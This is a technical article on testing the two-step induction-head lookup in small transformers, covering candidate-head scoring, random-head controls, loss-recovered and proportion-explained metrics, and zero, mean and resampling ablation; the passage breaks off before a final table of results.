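# Testing staged retrieval hypotheses in small transformers with path patching and causal scrubbing

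## Two-step lookup in a transformer and what a test must show

An induction head is an attention head that helps a transformer language model continue a phrase that has already occurred in the text. If a story has mentioned "Dursley" once and now reads "Durs", the induction head attends to the "ley" that followed "Durs" the first time and raises the probability of "ley" coming next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reported these heads in small transformers and explained from the weights how they operate. In this account, two heads work together. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, marks each position with the identity of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, finds the position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. The staged retrieval hypothesis is that a model looks up an earlier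 item in this way, with a head in an earlier layer writing an address and a head in a later layer matching it.

The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out the algorithm a trained network runs. It specifies which attention heads are involved and how they connect, so any of these details could be wrong. Researchers can test them by changing chosen activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on its predictions.

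### The parts of the model that the tests touch

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer might split "Dursley" into D, urs and ley. Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, which starts a running sum at the token's position called the residual stream. Every attention head reads from the residual stream and adds its output back into it. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so a head can read the output of heads in earlier layers but not in its own. After the last layer, a linear map turns the sum at each position into scores (logits) for the next token. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately, but the models in which Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism have only attention layers.

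An attention head applies three learned matrices to vectors in the residual stream. Let x_i be the vector at the current position i and x_j the vector at an earlier position j. The query is q_i = W_Q x_i, the key is k_j = W_K x_j and the value is v_j = W_V x_j. The dot product q_i · k_j is the score for position j, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij that sum to one. The head then adds W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j to the residual stream at i.

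Queries and keys determine where a head reads, and values determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can record a head's attention weights, hold them fixed and vary only the values. Intervention tests rely on this separation. In an ordinary run, the query, key and value are all computed from the same residual stream, but an experimenter can compute the key from one version of the stream and the query or value from another.

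### One lookup, position by position

In an example text, "Dursley" occupies positions 1 to 3, and "Durs" appears again at positions 41 and 42. The model has read up to position 42 and must predict the token at position 43.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | urs | "D came before" |
| 3 | ley | "urs came before" |
| 42 | urs | "D came before" |

At position 3, the previous-token head attends to position 2 and writes information about urs into the residual stream. The residual stream at position 3 then encodes both the current token, ley, and the previous token, urs. Because the residual stream has many dimensions, the two can occupy different subspaces without interfering.

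In the later layer, the induction head at position 42 computes its query from the current token, urs, and its keys from the marks. The mark at position 3 matches the query, so position 3 gets a high score and most of the attention. The value at position 3 comes from the embedding of ley, and the head's output raises the logit of ley at position 42.

The previous-token head writes its mark at every position, whether or not a later lookup will use it. This minimal version doesn't use the mark at position 42, though a model that also used it could match on two tokens, D and urs, instead of one. When the context holds no earlier copy of the current token, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing. The same heads still worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which tokens usually go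 together doesn't help.

### Why one attention layer cannot do this

In a one-layer model, the key at position 3 depends on the token ley and perhaps on the position number. It doesn't record that urs came before, so the query from the second urs has nothing to match. One layer can instead learn a fixed table of associations, for example that ley becomes more likely if it has already occurred and the current token is urs. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, and most heads in their one-layer models used them for copying. Such a table helps with pairs that were common in training, but not with a name the model has never seen.

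Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this formally in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision can solve the task on texts of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

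The proof uses texts of the form e1 f1 e2 f2 … ek fk ?, in which each f is an arbitrary bit and exactly one of the e's is a question mark. The correct answer is the bit that follows the earlier question mark. In one layer, each position's contribution to the final weighted average depends only on its own token, its position and the final query. Someone who knows all the bits, but not where the earlier question mark is, can therefore add up the bits' contributions and send the total in a message of about hmp bits. Someone who knows only where the question mark is can use that message to complete the average and get the answer. Because the same message must work for any of the k bits, it must be at least k bits long, where k = (n − 1)/2 for a text of n tokens. The required message length therefore grows with the text, so no one-layer model of fixed size can do the task once texts are long enough.

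Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the same diagnosis by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, in a learned proportion. With this change, one-layer models acquired the large benefit from earlier context that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. I take that as good evidence about what a single layer lacks.

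 It leaves open how an ordinary two-layer model makes up the lack.

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) constructs one possible design, a model with one head per layer. The first layer outputs each token paired with its predecessor, and the second matches on the pair. Training can produce much the same design. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on a synthetic lookup task, and its first-layer weights made each position attend to the one before. Models trained on ordinary text have more heads and more ways to combine them.

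### Three claims about three inputs

Elhage and colleagues expand the induction head's attention score into a sum of terms, each written A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q describes how earlier heads moved information between positions on its way to the query, A_k does the same for the key, and W describes how the two sides combine into a score. The minimal induction head needs a single term, Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W. Id means that nothing moved on the query side. A_prev is the attention pattern of the previous-token head. W has to give a high score when the tokens on the two sides are the same. With the copying step added, the account makes three claims that an experimenter can test separately:

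- The induction head's key at ley comes from the previous-token head, which wrote "urs came before" there.
- Its query at the second urs comes from the embedding of urs, with no earlier head in between.
- Its value at ley comes from the embedding of ley, again with no earlier head in between.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses this division in its experiments. Any of the three parts can be wrong while the others are right. For example, the match might work as described while part of the copied information reaches the value through another first-layer head.

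Elhage and colleagues' evidence for the account came mostly from the weights. To measure how strongly a later head reads from an earlier one, they multiplied the relevant matrices and compared the product's size with the sizes of its factors. Their original diagram showed one substantial type of connection, from a single first-layer head into the keys of the induction heads. A later correction traced an error in the diagram to a software bug. The corrected results kept the connection from the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. To test the value path, the team froze all attention patterns and removed every path that moved information through two heads in succession. The loss changed little, which supports the direct route, though an average over all text is weak evidence about the tokens where induction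 matters. Later intervention work, including *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, found that information reaches the induction heads by more routes than the minimal account allows.

### What an attention pattern leaves open

A plot of attention weights shows where a head reads, but not which later component, if any, uses what the head writes. A previous-token head produces the same stripe next to the diagonal whether its output feeds the induction head's keys, feeds some other head's values, or goes straight to the logits and helps predict common three-token phrases. A head with large attention weights may also move little information, because heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is close to zero.

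The induction head's own attention pattern is more informative, but different mechanisms can produce it. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of an alternative in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the Dursley example, an earlier head at position 42 would attend to the previous urs at position 2 and copy that token's position into the residual stream. The induction head's query would then shift that position forward by one and attend to position 3. The final pattern is the same, but this mechanism uses no previous-token head, and the claims about key and query are both false. It needs positional information in the residual stream, and Anthropic's small models do not put any there.

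Heads with the same pattern can also compute different things. Saanum (2025) found that some take account of the tokens before the earlier occurrence, and so favour the successors that predict what comes next. The LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* explains the confusion caused by using the name "induction head" for both a behaviour and a mechanism. Because the two are distinct, finding the behaviour is a reason to test for the mechanism.

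### Needed, connected, sufficient

To test whether each head is needed, an experimenter can ablate it, replacing its activation so that it no longer carries information about the text, and check whether the model still predicts "ley". A large drop in performance shows that the model depended on the head. A small drop is harder to interpret, since a second head may compensate by doing the same work.

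Removing the previous-token head might cause a large drop in performance even if the head does not act through the induction head's key, because it might contribute to the prediction directly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests for this direct contribution in a two-layer model trained on a lookup task. The experiment removed the first layer's outputs while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first layer's direct contribution hardly mattered at the end of training, though it had mattered earlier. Because the experiment protected the second layer's queries, keys and values together, it does not show which of them the first layer was serving, and finding out requires an intervention on the key alone.

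A separate test checks whether the claimed links are sufficient. The experimenter keeps the activations from the original text on the links that the hypothesis names and replaces those on all other links with activations from a different text. If the prediction survives, the named links carry enough information to produce it. If it does not, the hypothesis is incomplete, even when every head it names is needed. Links may also be sufficient without being needed, as when either of two redundant routes can produce the prediction. A successful test shows where the behaviour is located but not what the parts compute, a limit that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state for their own method.

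### The wider claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues hypothesize much more broadly that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They define in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and measure it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token. They define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, without requiring the two-step mechanism. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying).

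Much of the paper's evidence comes from watching 34 models train. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared during the same short period in which the benefit from context rose from under 0.15 nats, the unit of loss, to about 0.4. This is a correlation, since other things could have changed in the same period. The altered keys described above are stronger evidence because the experimenters chose what to change. For large models, the paper adds examples, such as heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test and also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. It also argues from the mechanism known in small models and from the similarity of training curves across sizes.

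The strongest evidence comes from ablations in small attention-only models, where removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence as strong and causal for those models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) later complicated the picture for large models by describing a second route that copies whole words rather than single tokens.

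For the staged retrieval hypothesis, these ablations show that the induction heads are needed. They do not test the link from the previous-token head, and none of the paper's six lines of argument runs a model on the claimed links alone. The measure of in-context learning can also mislead. Ablating most of the other heads made in-context learning appear to increase, probably because the damaged models predicted worse without context, so context improved their predictions more.

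## Choosing candidate heads, test text and a score

Before changing any activation, an experimenter has to decide which heads the hypothesis is about, which text to run the model on and how to measure how much the change worsens the model's performance.

### Scoring heads by where they attend

The usual text for finding induction heads is a run of random tokens followed by an exact copy. If the run has N tokens, the first copy fills positions 1 to N and the second fills positions N + 1 to 2N. The token at position i in the second copy also stands at position i − N, and its successor stands at i − N + 1. An induction head should attend to that successor. The induction score is the average attention weight that a head gives it:

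I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a_{i, i−N+1}, with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a_{i,j} is the attention weight from position i to position j. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give this formula with N = 1,000. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.001. The matching score for a previous-token head is the average weight on the position just before:

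P = 1/(2N − 1) · Σ a_{i, i−1}, with i running from 2 to 2N

A useful check is to run the code on a head whose pattern is already known. A pure previous-token head, for example, should have an induction score near zero. Bajaj and colleagues report induction scores that average between 0.26 and 0.54 across all heads, depending on the model. By the formula, an average of 0.54 would mean that a typical head puts more than half its attention on one position out of more than a thousand. That is implausible for models whose heads do many different jobs, so the software probably computed something other than this formula.

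In a very small model, plots of the attention weights may be enough to choose candidate heads. One two-layer attention-only model studied with causal scrubbing had eight heads per layer. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", two second-layer heads attended like induction heads. One first-layer head attended mostly to the preceding token, but on some words it attended to the current token or the start of the text.

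Larger models need a cut-off. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides a head's attention to the target by the share that an even spread would give:

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1/(T − k))

T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. Xu counts a head as an induction head if its selectivity is at least 50. In Xu's 256-token texts with a single target, a head reaches 50 by giving the target only about a fifth of its attention. The formula cannot give more than 255 for these texts, yet Xu reports 27,776 for one previous-token head. The calculation must therefore divide by something smaller than the formula does, probably the attention the head actually gives to the other positions.

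The best selectivity cut-off for choosing heads differs between models. Xu tested this on random texts in which one token appears twice and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, got 4.05% of these right. Ablating the three heads with selectivity of at least 50 cut its accuracy to 0.25%, and ablating the eleven heads above 10 cut it to zero. In OLMo 1B, another open model of that size, ablating two heads above 100 cut accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%.

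A head can also show two attention patterns. One head in the smaller Pythia 410M attends mainly to the first token, but its induction selectivity is 124, and ablating it alone halved the model's accuracy on the lookup. Labelling each head by its strongest pattern would have missed this one, so it is better to score every head on every pattern.

### Heads that the scores miss

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how much of the copying depends on the top-scoring heads. Wang measured the gain from repetition, which is the average loss on the first copy of a random block minus the average loss on the second. Wang then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads with constant averages and computed the share of the gain this removed. Wang repeated the test on a larger group of heads that appear from their weights to read strongly from one another's outputs.

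| Model | Five top scorers | Heads in the larger group | Larger group without the five | Whole larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8% | 30 | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 47 | 75.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 184 | 102.0% | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 32 | 100.5% | 101.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0% | 25 | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 96.9% | 97.1% |

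Ablating the five top-scoring heads destroys between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The highest figure, for GPT-Neo, is weak evidence because ablating 32 random heads from outside the group typically destroyed 63.5% of that model's gain. Wang reports GPT-Neo only as a caveat. In the two larger GPT-2 models, where the figures are low, the top scorers may still contribute to copying, since other heads may compensate when those five are ablated. Five heads may also be too few in GPT-2 large, which has 720. Wang did not ablate the top 20 or 50 scorers, so the results do not show whether the score ranks heads poorly or whether more heads needed to be ablated.

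Previous-token heads raise the same difficulty. In GPT-2, the weights suggest that one previous-token head writes more strongly than any other head to the keys of all five induction heads, but ablating it alone removed only 1.9% of the gain. Xu instead ablated every head with a strong previous-token pattern, eight or nine per model, in three models with about a billion active parameters. Accuracy on the lookup fell to between 0% and 0.30%. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that several heads can supply the address. Xu's random controls for this experiment may not match the ablated groups in size, because their results are identical to those printed for the much smaller groups of induction heads.

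A head that the model needs can also have a negligible induction score. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found one in OLMoE, a model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The head attends from the current token to an earlier copy of the same token, whereas an induction head would attend to the token after that copy. Its induction selectivity never rose above 1 at any training checkpoint Xu sampled. Yet ablating it lowered accuracy on the lookup by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.48 for random heads in the same layer.

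OLMoE's accuracy was only about 4.8% before the ablation, so the head accounts for roughly two-thirds of it. That low baseline makes the measurement delicate, and Xu shows the effect in only one model. Xu interprets the head as finding the earlier occurrence for the induction heads. The standard two-step account has no such head, because the induction head's own query and key do the matching. A duplicate-finding head would fit better with the other mechanism Olsson and colleagues describe, in which an earlier head passes the position of the first copy to the induction head's query. The ablation doesn't show which of the induction head's inputs the ablated head affects.

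The scores also have to come from the same version of the model as the test. Xu followed three models through training and compared the heads that were among the first to pass the induction screen with those that passed it at the end. Only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads no longer showed the induction pattern at all by the end of training.

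### Random heads as a control

Ablating any small set of heads may damage a model, so the drop in performance from ablating the candidates needs to be compared with the drop from ablating other heads. Xu picks these at random from the non-candidate heads, taking as many from each layer as there are candidates in it. Matching the layers is necessary because some layers affect the output much more than others.

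In one of Xu's experiments, a model with 51 million parameters learned to read a secret code early in a text and repeat it when asked. Ablating four candidate heads in its first layer cut accuracy from 0.843 to 0.151, while ablating four other heads in that layer as a control left it at 0.847. Ablating all sixteen heads in the layer lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 0.129, but more than doubled the loss on ordinary text. Retrieval in that layer therefore depended mainly on the four candidates. The task is looser than copying the token after an earlier match, so the result supports the use of this control more than any particular account of induction.

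Ablating control heads often has an effect too. In a model with 124 million parameters, ablating six candidate heads cut lookup accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, but ablating six random heads from the same layers also cut it to 10.6%. Xu describes the candidates' effect as about four times larger, but it is 2.8 times larger when calculated from the printed accuracies.

Ablating random heads can improve a model's score. Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 words, followed by one word repeated from the middle of the list. They then measured the probability of the word that had followed it in the list. Ablating 100 random heads raised that probability in every model except the base version of Gemma. The researchers suggest that some heads normally compete with the induction heads.

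A single random draw is therefore a weak control. For Pythia 1B, Xu first reported a draw that raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with a mean of 8.02%. In the two-layer model described above, the layer containing the two induction heads has six other heads. These form only fifteen pairs, so an experimenter can ablate every pair instead of sampling.

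A very large candidate set can leave too few other heads for matched controls. Wang's group of heads in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Many layers had too few heads outside the group, so the matched controls had to include 222 heads from it, and they typically destroyed 90.5% of the gain. Controls drawn only from outside the group destroyed 2.9%, but they no longer matched the group's distribution across layers.

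### Random tokens or real text

Repeated random tokens are the cleanest test of whether a model can copy from context, because nothing else helps it predict the second copy. Wang uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. GPT-2's average loss is 12.61 on the first copy and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. With the five top-scoring heads ablated, the losses are 12.51 and 7.65, and the gain falls to 4.86. That is 39.2% of the original gain, so Wang reports that 60.8% was destroyed. Reporting both losses is good practice, because the gain also changes when the model gets better or worse at predicting the first copy.

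GPT-2 was trained on ordinary language, so it assigns very low probabilities to the random tokens in these texts. On the first copy, it does worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 10.8. This high initial loss makes the gain from copying unusually large.

An exact repeat also doesn't show how many tokens the model needs to match. Once the second copy is under way, the current token and those before it all match earlier ones, so a head that matches one token and a head that matches three would both succeed. In Xu's texts, only the current token recurs, with different filler before it. Accuracy on those texts is between 1% and 5% in the models with a billion active parameters. One likely reason is that a single repeated token is weak evidence that a whole phrase is about to repeat.

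Testing when a model uses induction in practice requires text such as web text, where a repeated word may or may not be followed by the same word as before. In repeated random text, copying is always correct. But induction contributes little at most positions in web text, and most of the loss comes from predictions unrelated to it. When the causal scrubbing researchers scored their hypotheses on all tokens, the percentage of loss recovered was lower than on a selected subset.

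### Filtering web text by its last token

Their subset contains web text that stops at a token after which induction tends to help. They chose those tokens by comparing two simple ways of predicting the next token over a large body of text. The first uses bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows another across all the text. The second adjusts those statistics based on what came earlier in the current document.

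For a current token A and its actual successor B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Look up the bigram probability of B after A, and compute the loss it gives.
2. Find all earlier occurrences of A in the same document. Let m be the number followed by B and n the number followed by something else.
3. Compute an adjusted probability, P = σ(log P_bigram(B | A) − log P_bigram(not B | A) + β(m − n)), and the loss it gives. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and β sets how much each earlier occurrence counts.
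4. Average both losses over all occurrences of A. If the bigram loss is higher by at least a chosen margin, put A on the list.
5. Cut documents off at tokens on the list, and score the model only on the token that comes next.

Suppose "ley" follows "urs" with a bigram probability of 0.2 and β is 1. If "ley" has already followed "urs" twice in the document, the adjusted probability is 0.65, and the loss on "ley" falls from 1.61 to 0.43. If other tokens followed "urs" both times, the adjusted probability is 0.03 and the loss rises to 3.42. A token gets on the list only if the adjustment lowers the total loss on the tokens that follow it, measured over the whole body of text. Tokens inside names do well by this standard, but a word like "the" does poorly because almost anything can follow it.

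The filter uses the actual successors only to build the list, not to select examples. Once "urs" is on the list, a text ending in "urs" stays in the test even if "urs" hasn't occurred before or the next token is the "ary" of "bursary". The model also has no access to the next token when it makes its prediction, so whether it copies can depend only on the context. The test set includes cases where copying is right and cases where it is wrong.

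Selecting only the successes would remove that decision from the test. An explanation in which the model always copies the earlier successor would look excellent, because copying would be correct in all the remaining examples. Examples chosen for their low loss also include some lucky predictions, which almost any disturbance to the model makes worse, so the heads under study would appear more important than they are.

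Xu's test on web text keeps only positions where the correct next token has already appeared in the context. This is reasonable for checking whether heads found on random text also matter on real text. At these positions, ablating four induction heads in OLMoE hurt accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads. But because the selection depends on the correct answer, it leaves out many cases where the model should not have copied.

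Filtering by the current token still narrows the claim, because a good result applies only to text ending in tokens on the list. The list also depends on β, the margin and a rule that matches one token at a time. The researchers guessed that other reasonable lists would give similar results.

### Loss recovered and proportion explained

On the filtered text, the two-layer model had an average loss of 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on another text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what an explanation of the induction heads has to account for. If L is the average loss, the score is

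loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_hypothesis) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_hypothesis is the loss when only the paths named by the hypothesis carry information from the original text. An explanation that recovers 35% of the loss lowers it by 0.35 × 0.053, or about 0.019, from 0.213 to about 0.194, which is still 0.034 above the original. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 0.85 in the original model, 0.81 without the induction heads and 0.82 under the hypothesis. Percentages make these differences in the model's predictions look larger than they are.

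The score isn't a true fraction. A loss of 0.150 would count as 119% recovered and a loss of 0.220 as −13%. It also compares only averages, so gains on some tokens can offset losses on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a score that prevents this by measuring the change on each token before averaging. If ℓ is the loss on a single token, then

proportion explained = 1 − mean |ℓ_hypothesis − ℓ_original| / mean |ℓ_baseline − ℓ_original|

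For example, if the loss changes by an average of 0.04 under the hypothesis and 0.10 under the baseline, ignoring the sign of each change, the proportion explained is 60%. This score cannot exceed 100%, but it is negative when the hypothesis changes the losses more than the baseline does. The averages 0.160, 0.194 and 0.213 are not enough to calculate it, because they can come from small changes on every token or from large changes that mostly cancel.

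### How the baseline changes the percentage

Both scores depend on what counts as zero. For the induction heads, zero was the loss of the model with those heads ablated. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines loss recovered by shuffling the correct answers, so that each prediction is scored against the next token from some other text, and taking the resulting loss as zero. That loss is higher than the loss of a sensible guess made without any information, because the model often assigns high probability to an answer unrelated to the shuffled label.

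The two baselines can give very different percentages for the same result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that shuffling the answers gave the two-layer model a loss of 5.0 and that an intermediate baseline, such as ablating the entire second layer, gave 1.0. The losses of 0.213 and 0.194 are the ones worked out above.

| Baseline | Loss counted as 0% | Score with induction heads ablated (loss 0.213) | Score of the hypothesis (loss 0.194) |
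|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads ablated | 0.213 | 0% | 35% |
| Entire second layer ablated | 1.0 | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Answers shuffled | 5.0 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

With shuffled answers as the baseline, a claim that the induction heads contribute nothing would score almost 99%. That baseline makes sense for an explanation of everything the model does on the text, because someone who knew nothing about the model would have no idea how its predictions relate to the answers. It is a poor choice for judging an explanation of two heads, because nearly all of the score comes from the rest of the model.

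The narrower baseline magnifies noise because it means dividing by a number as small as 0.053. An error of 0.005 in the measured loss moves the score by about nine percentage points. The researchers reduced this problem by pairing each text with one fixed replacement text and using the same pairs in every experiment, so that differences between hypotheses didn't depend on which replacements were drawn.

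## What to put in place of a removed activation: zero, mean or resampled values

The baseline loss of 0.213 came from running the two-layer model with its induction heads' outputs replaced by their outputs on another text. Setting those outputs to zero or to their mean would probably have given a different loss, and so a different percentage for the same explanation. The choice of replacement also determines which claim about a head the experiment tests.

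### Three replacements and three claims

Let A(x) be a component's activation, such as a head's output, on text x. Let M(x, a) be the model's prediction on x when the experimenter sets that activation to a.

| Method | Prediction | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x, 0) | The model can do without the component |
| Mean ablation | M(x, μ), where μ is the average of A over the dataset | The model needs only the component's average output |
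| Resampling ablation | M(x, A(x′)), where x′ is another text drawn from the dataset | The component carries no relevant information about this text |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the differences easier to see by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation from that average, A(x) = μ + d(x). Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes d(x). Resampling keeps μ and replaces d(x) with d(x′), the deviation on another input. If a head writes the same large vector on every text and later layers rely on it, mean ablation and resampling will change nothing, but zero ablation may do a lot of damage.

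Researchers also use these names for other operations. Bajaj and colleagues use "zero ablation" for setting a head's attention scores to minus infinity and "mean ablation" for setting them to their mean. When the scores are all equal, the head still reads from every position and outputs the average of what it reads. That average depends on the text, so it isn't the head's average output over a dataset.

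Mean ablation also requires deciding how to average across token positions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute a separate average for each position. If only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation and still carries information about the prompt, so they average the later positions together. When they set activations to zero, they leave those at the padding token at the start of each text unchanged, because heads may read from it by default.

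### A lookup with ten positions

An idealised example shows what each replacement does to the two-step lookup. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each head reads it. An induction head can attend to ten positions, each holding a different token, and its keys contain only the marks that the previous-token head wrote. The position with the matching mark has a score of 8, and the other nine have scores of 0. The attention to the match is

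e⁸ / (e⁸ + 9) ≈ 0.997

If one vector c replaces the previous-token head's output at all ten positions, every key is the same, so every score equals some number s. The attention to each position is then e^s / (10e^s) = 0.1, whatever s is. Zero ablation and mean ablation therefore have the same effect if the same mean is used at every position. A separate mean for each position could behave differently on prompts built from a template. If "ley" is always at position 3 with "urs" before it, the mean at position 3 still encodes that "urs" came before, so the lookup still works.

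A resampled output varies from position to position, but it encodes the previous tokens of another text. If the current token is "urs" and the other text has no "urs" in the relevant positions, no key matches and attention is again uniform. If the other text has "urs" at position 6, the previous-token head's output at position 7 encodes "urs", so the induction head attends to position 7 of the original text with a weight of 0.997 and copies the token there.

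To see the effect on the loss, suppose the ten tokens are the only possible predictions and the induction head adds six times its attention weight on each token to that token's logit.

| Previous-token head's output | Attention to correct position | Probability of correct token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.02 |
| Zero, mean or any one vector everywhere | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.30 |
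| From another text with no match | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| From another text with one false match | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 6.00 |

In the last row the model does far worse than guessing. False matches should be rare when the current token is "urs" and common when it is "the", because almost any other text contains "the" several times. So resampling the same head can do more damage on some tokens than on others, even where the head's role is the same.

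In real models, the keys also contain information from the token embeddings and other heads, and layer normalisation prevents a constant shift from cancelling exactly. The previous-token head may also affect the prediction through other paths, where replacing its output with zero can have a different effect from replacing it with the mean.

### Three objections to zero and mean ablation

*Causal scrubbing* favors resampling for three reasons. The first is that zeros and means take the model outside its normal range of activations in an arbitrary way. If a head's outputs form two clusters, for example, the mean may lie in the gap between them, where training never required the model to behave sensibly.

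How often this happens depends on the component. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) plots the values of individual coordinates of attention heads' outputs in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in masked words. Most were roughly symmetric around zero, so zero and the mean were both ordinary values. A minority were centred elsewhere, and some had two peaks with neither at zero. These plots only partly answer the objection, because a vector can be abnormal even if each of its coordinates is in its usual range.

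Resampling can also produce unnatural activations. The head really does produce the resampled output on some text, but the rest of the residual stream still comes from the original text, and the combination may not occur naturally. In the Dursley example, the stream at position 3 might contain "ley" together with a mark indicating that "Mrs" came before it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves a similar result for nearly all shapes.

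The second objection is that zeros and means can mislead by raising or lowering the measured score. Suppose that none of a module's ordinary values affects a model's numerical answer, but that its mean is not an ordinary value and adds 1 to the answer. The correct answer is 10. If the model normally outputs 12, mean ablation raises the squared error from 4 to 9, and the module looks useful. If the model normally outputs 8, the error falls from 4 to 1, and the module looks harmful. Resampling leaves both errors at 4, correctly showing that the module doesn't matter.

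This is a good argument for resampling to test whether a component is irrelevant, but less so for measuring how much a relevant component matters. If resampling moved the answer up or down by 1 at random, the average squared error would rise from 4 to 5 in both cases. Part of that increase comes from the random variation the experimenter introduced.

The third objection is that zero and mean ablation remove variation that the model uses. The researchers imagine a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The model normally relies on M1 and M2, but M3 takes over when dropout removes M2. Suppose that M2 normally outputs +1 or −1 and that M3 acts only when M2's output is 0. The mean of M2's output is also 0, so zero and mean ablation both activate M3, and M2 appears to have done nothing. Resampling gives M2's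 output the wrong sign about half the time while M3 stays off, so the model does much worse.

Li and Janson draw nearly the opposite lesson from dropout. They argue that in a model trained with dropout, zero means that a component is missing, so zero ablation accurately measures the damage from losing it. The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. Zero ablation correctly shows that the model can do without M2, while resampling correctly shows that it still uses M2 on ordinary text. Zero ablation is misleading only if its result is taken as evidence that M2 was idle.

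The researchers call their example somewhat unrealistic, but in a language model, a second head that can supply the address could have the same role as M3.

### Missing information and wrong information

Li and Janson object to resampling mainly because it mixes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed. Spoofing is the damage caused by the information the replacement adds, which can make the model treat one text as another or combine conflicting information.

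They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and gets all its information from one component. On x, it gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. With the component's activation from x′, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The false match in the ten-position example has a similar but smaller effect, where deletion accounts for a loss of 2.30 and spoofing raises it to 6.00.

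The mean can sometimes approximate the average result of many resampled runs with less compute, but it works well only if the later computation is close to linear, and attention is not. In the ten-position example, suppose every resampled text produces exactly one match, equally likely to fall at any position. Averaged over many draws, each position gets a tenth of the attention, just as under mean ablation. But the average loss is 5.40, compared with 2.30 under mean ablation, because in nine draws out of ten the head puts most of its attention on a wrong position.

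Resampling the induction head's own output can also add wrong information. In the text that supplies the replacement, the head may have found a match and raised the probability of "Potter". The replacement then makes "Potter" more likely where the model should predict "ley". Some of the rise from 0.160 to 0.213 in the two-layer model may therefore come from raising wrong tokens, as well as from failing to raise the right ones.

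Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods on a larger scale by ablating randomly chosen coordinates of attention outputs. They included a method of their own, peak ablation, which sets each coordinate to its most common value. With half the coordinates ablated in Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, next-token accuracy fell as follows:

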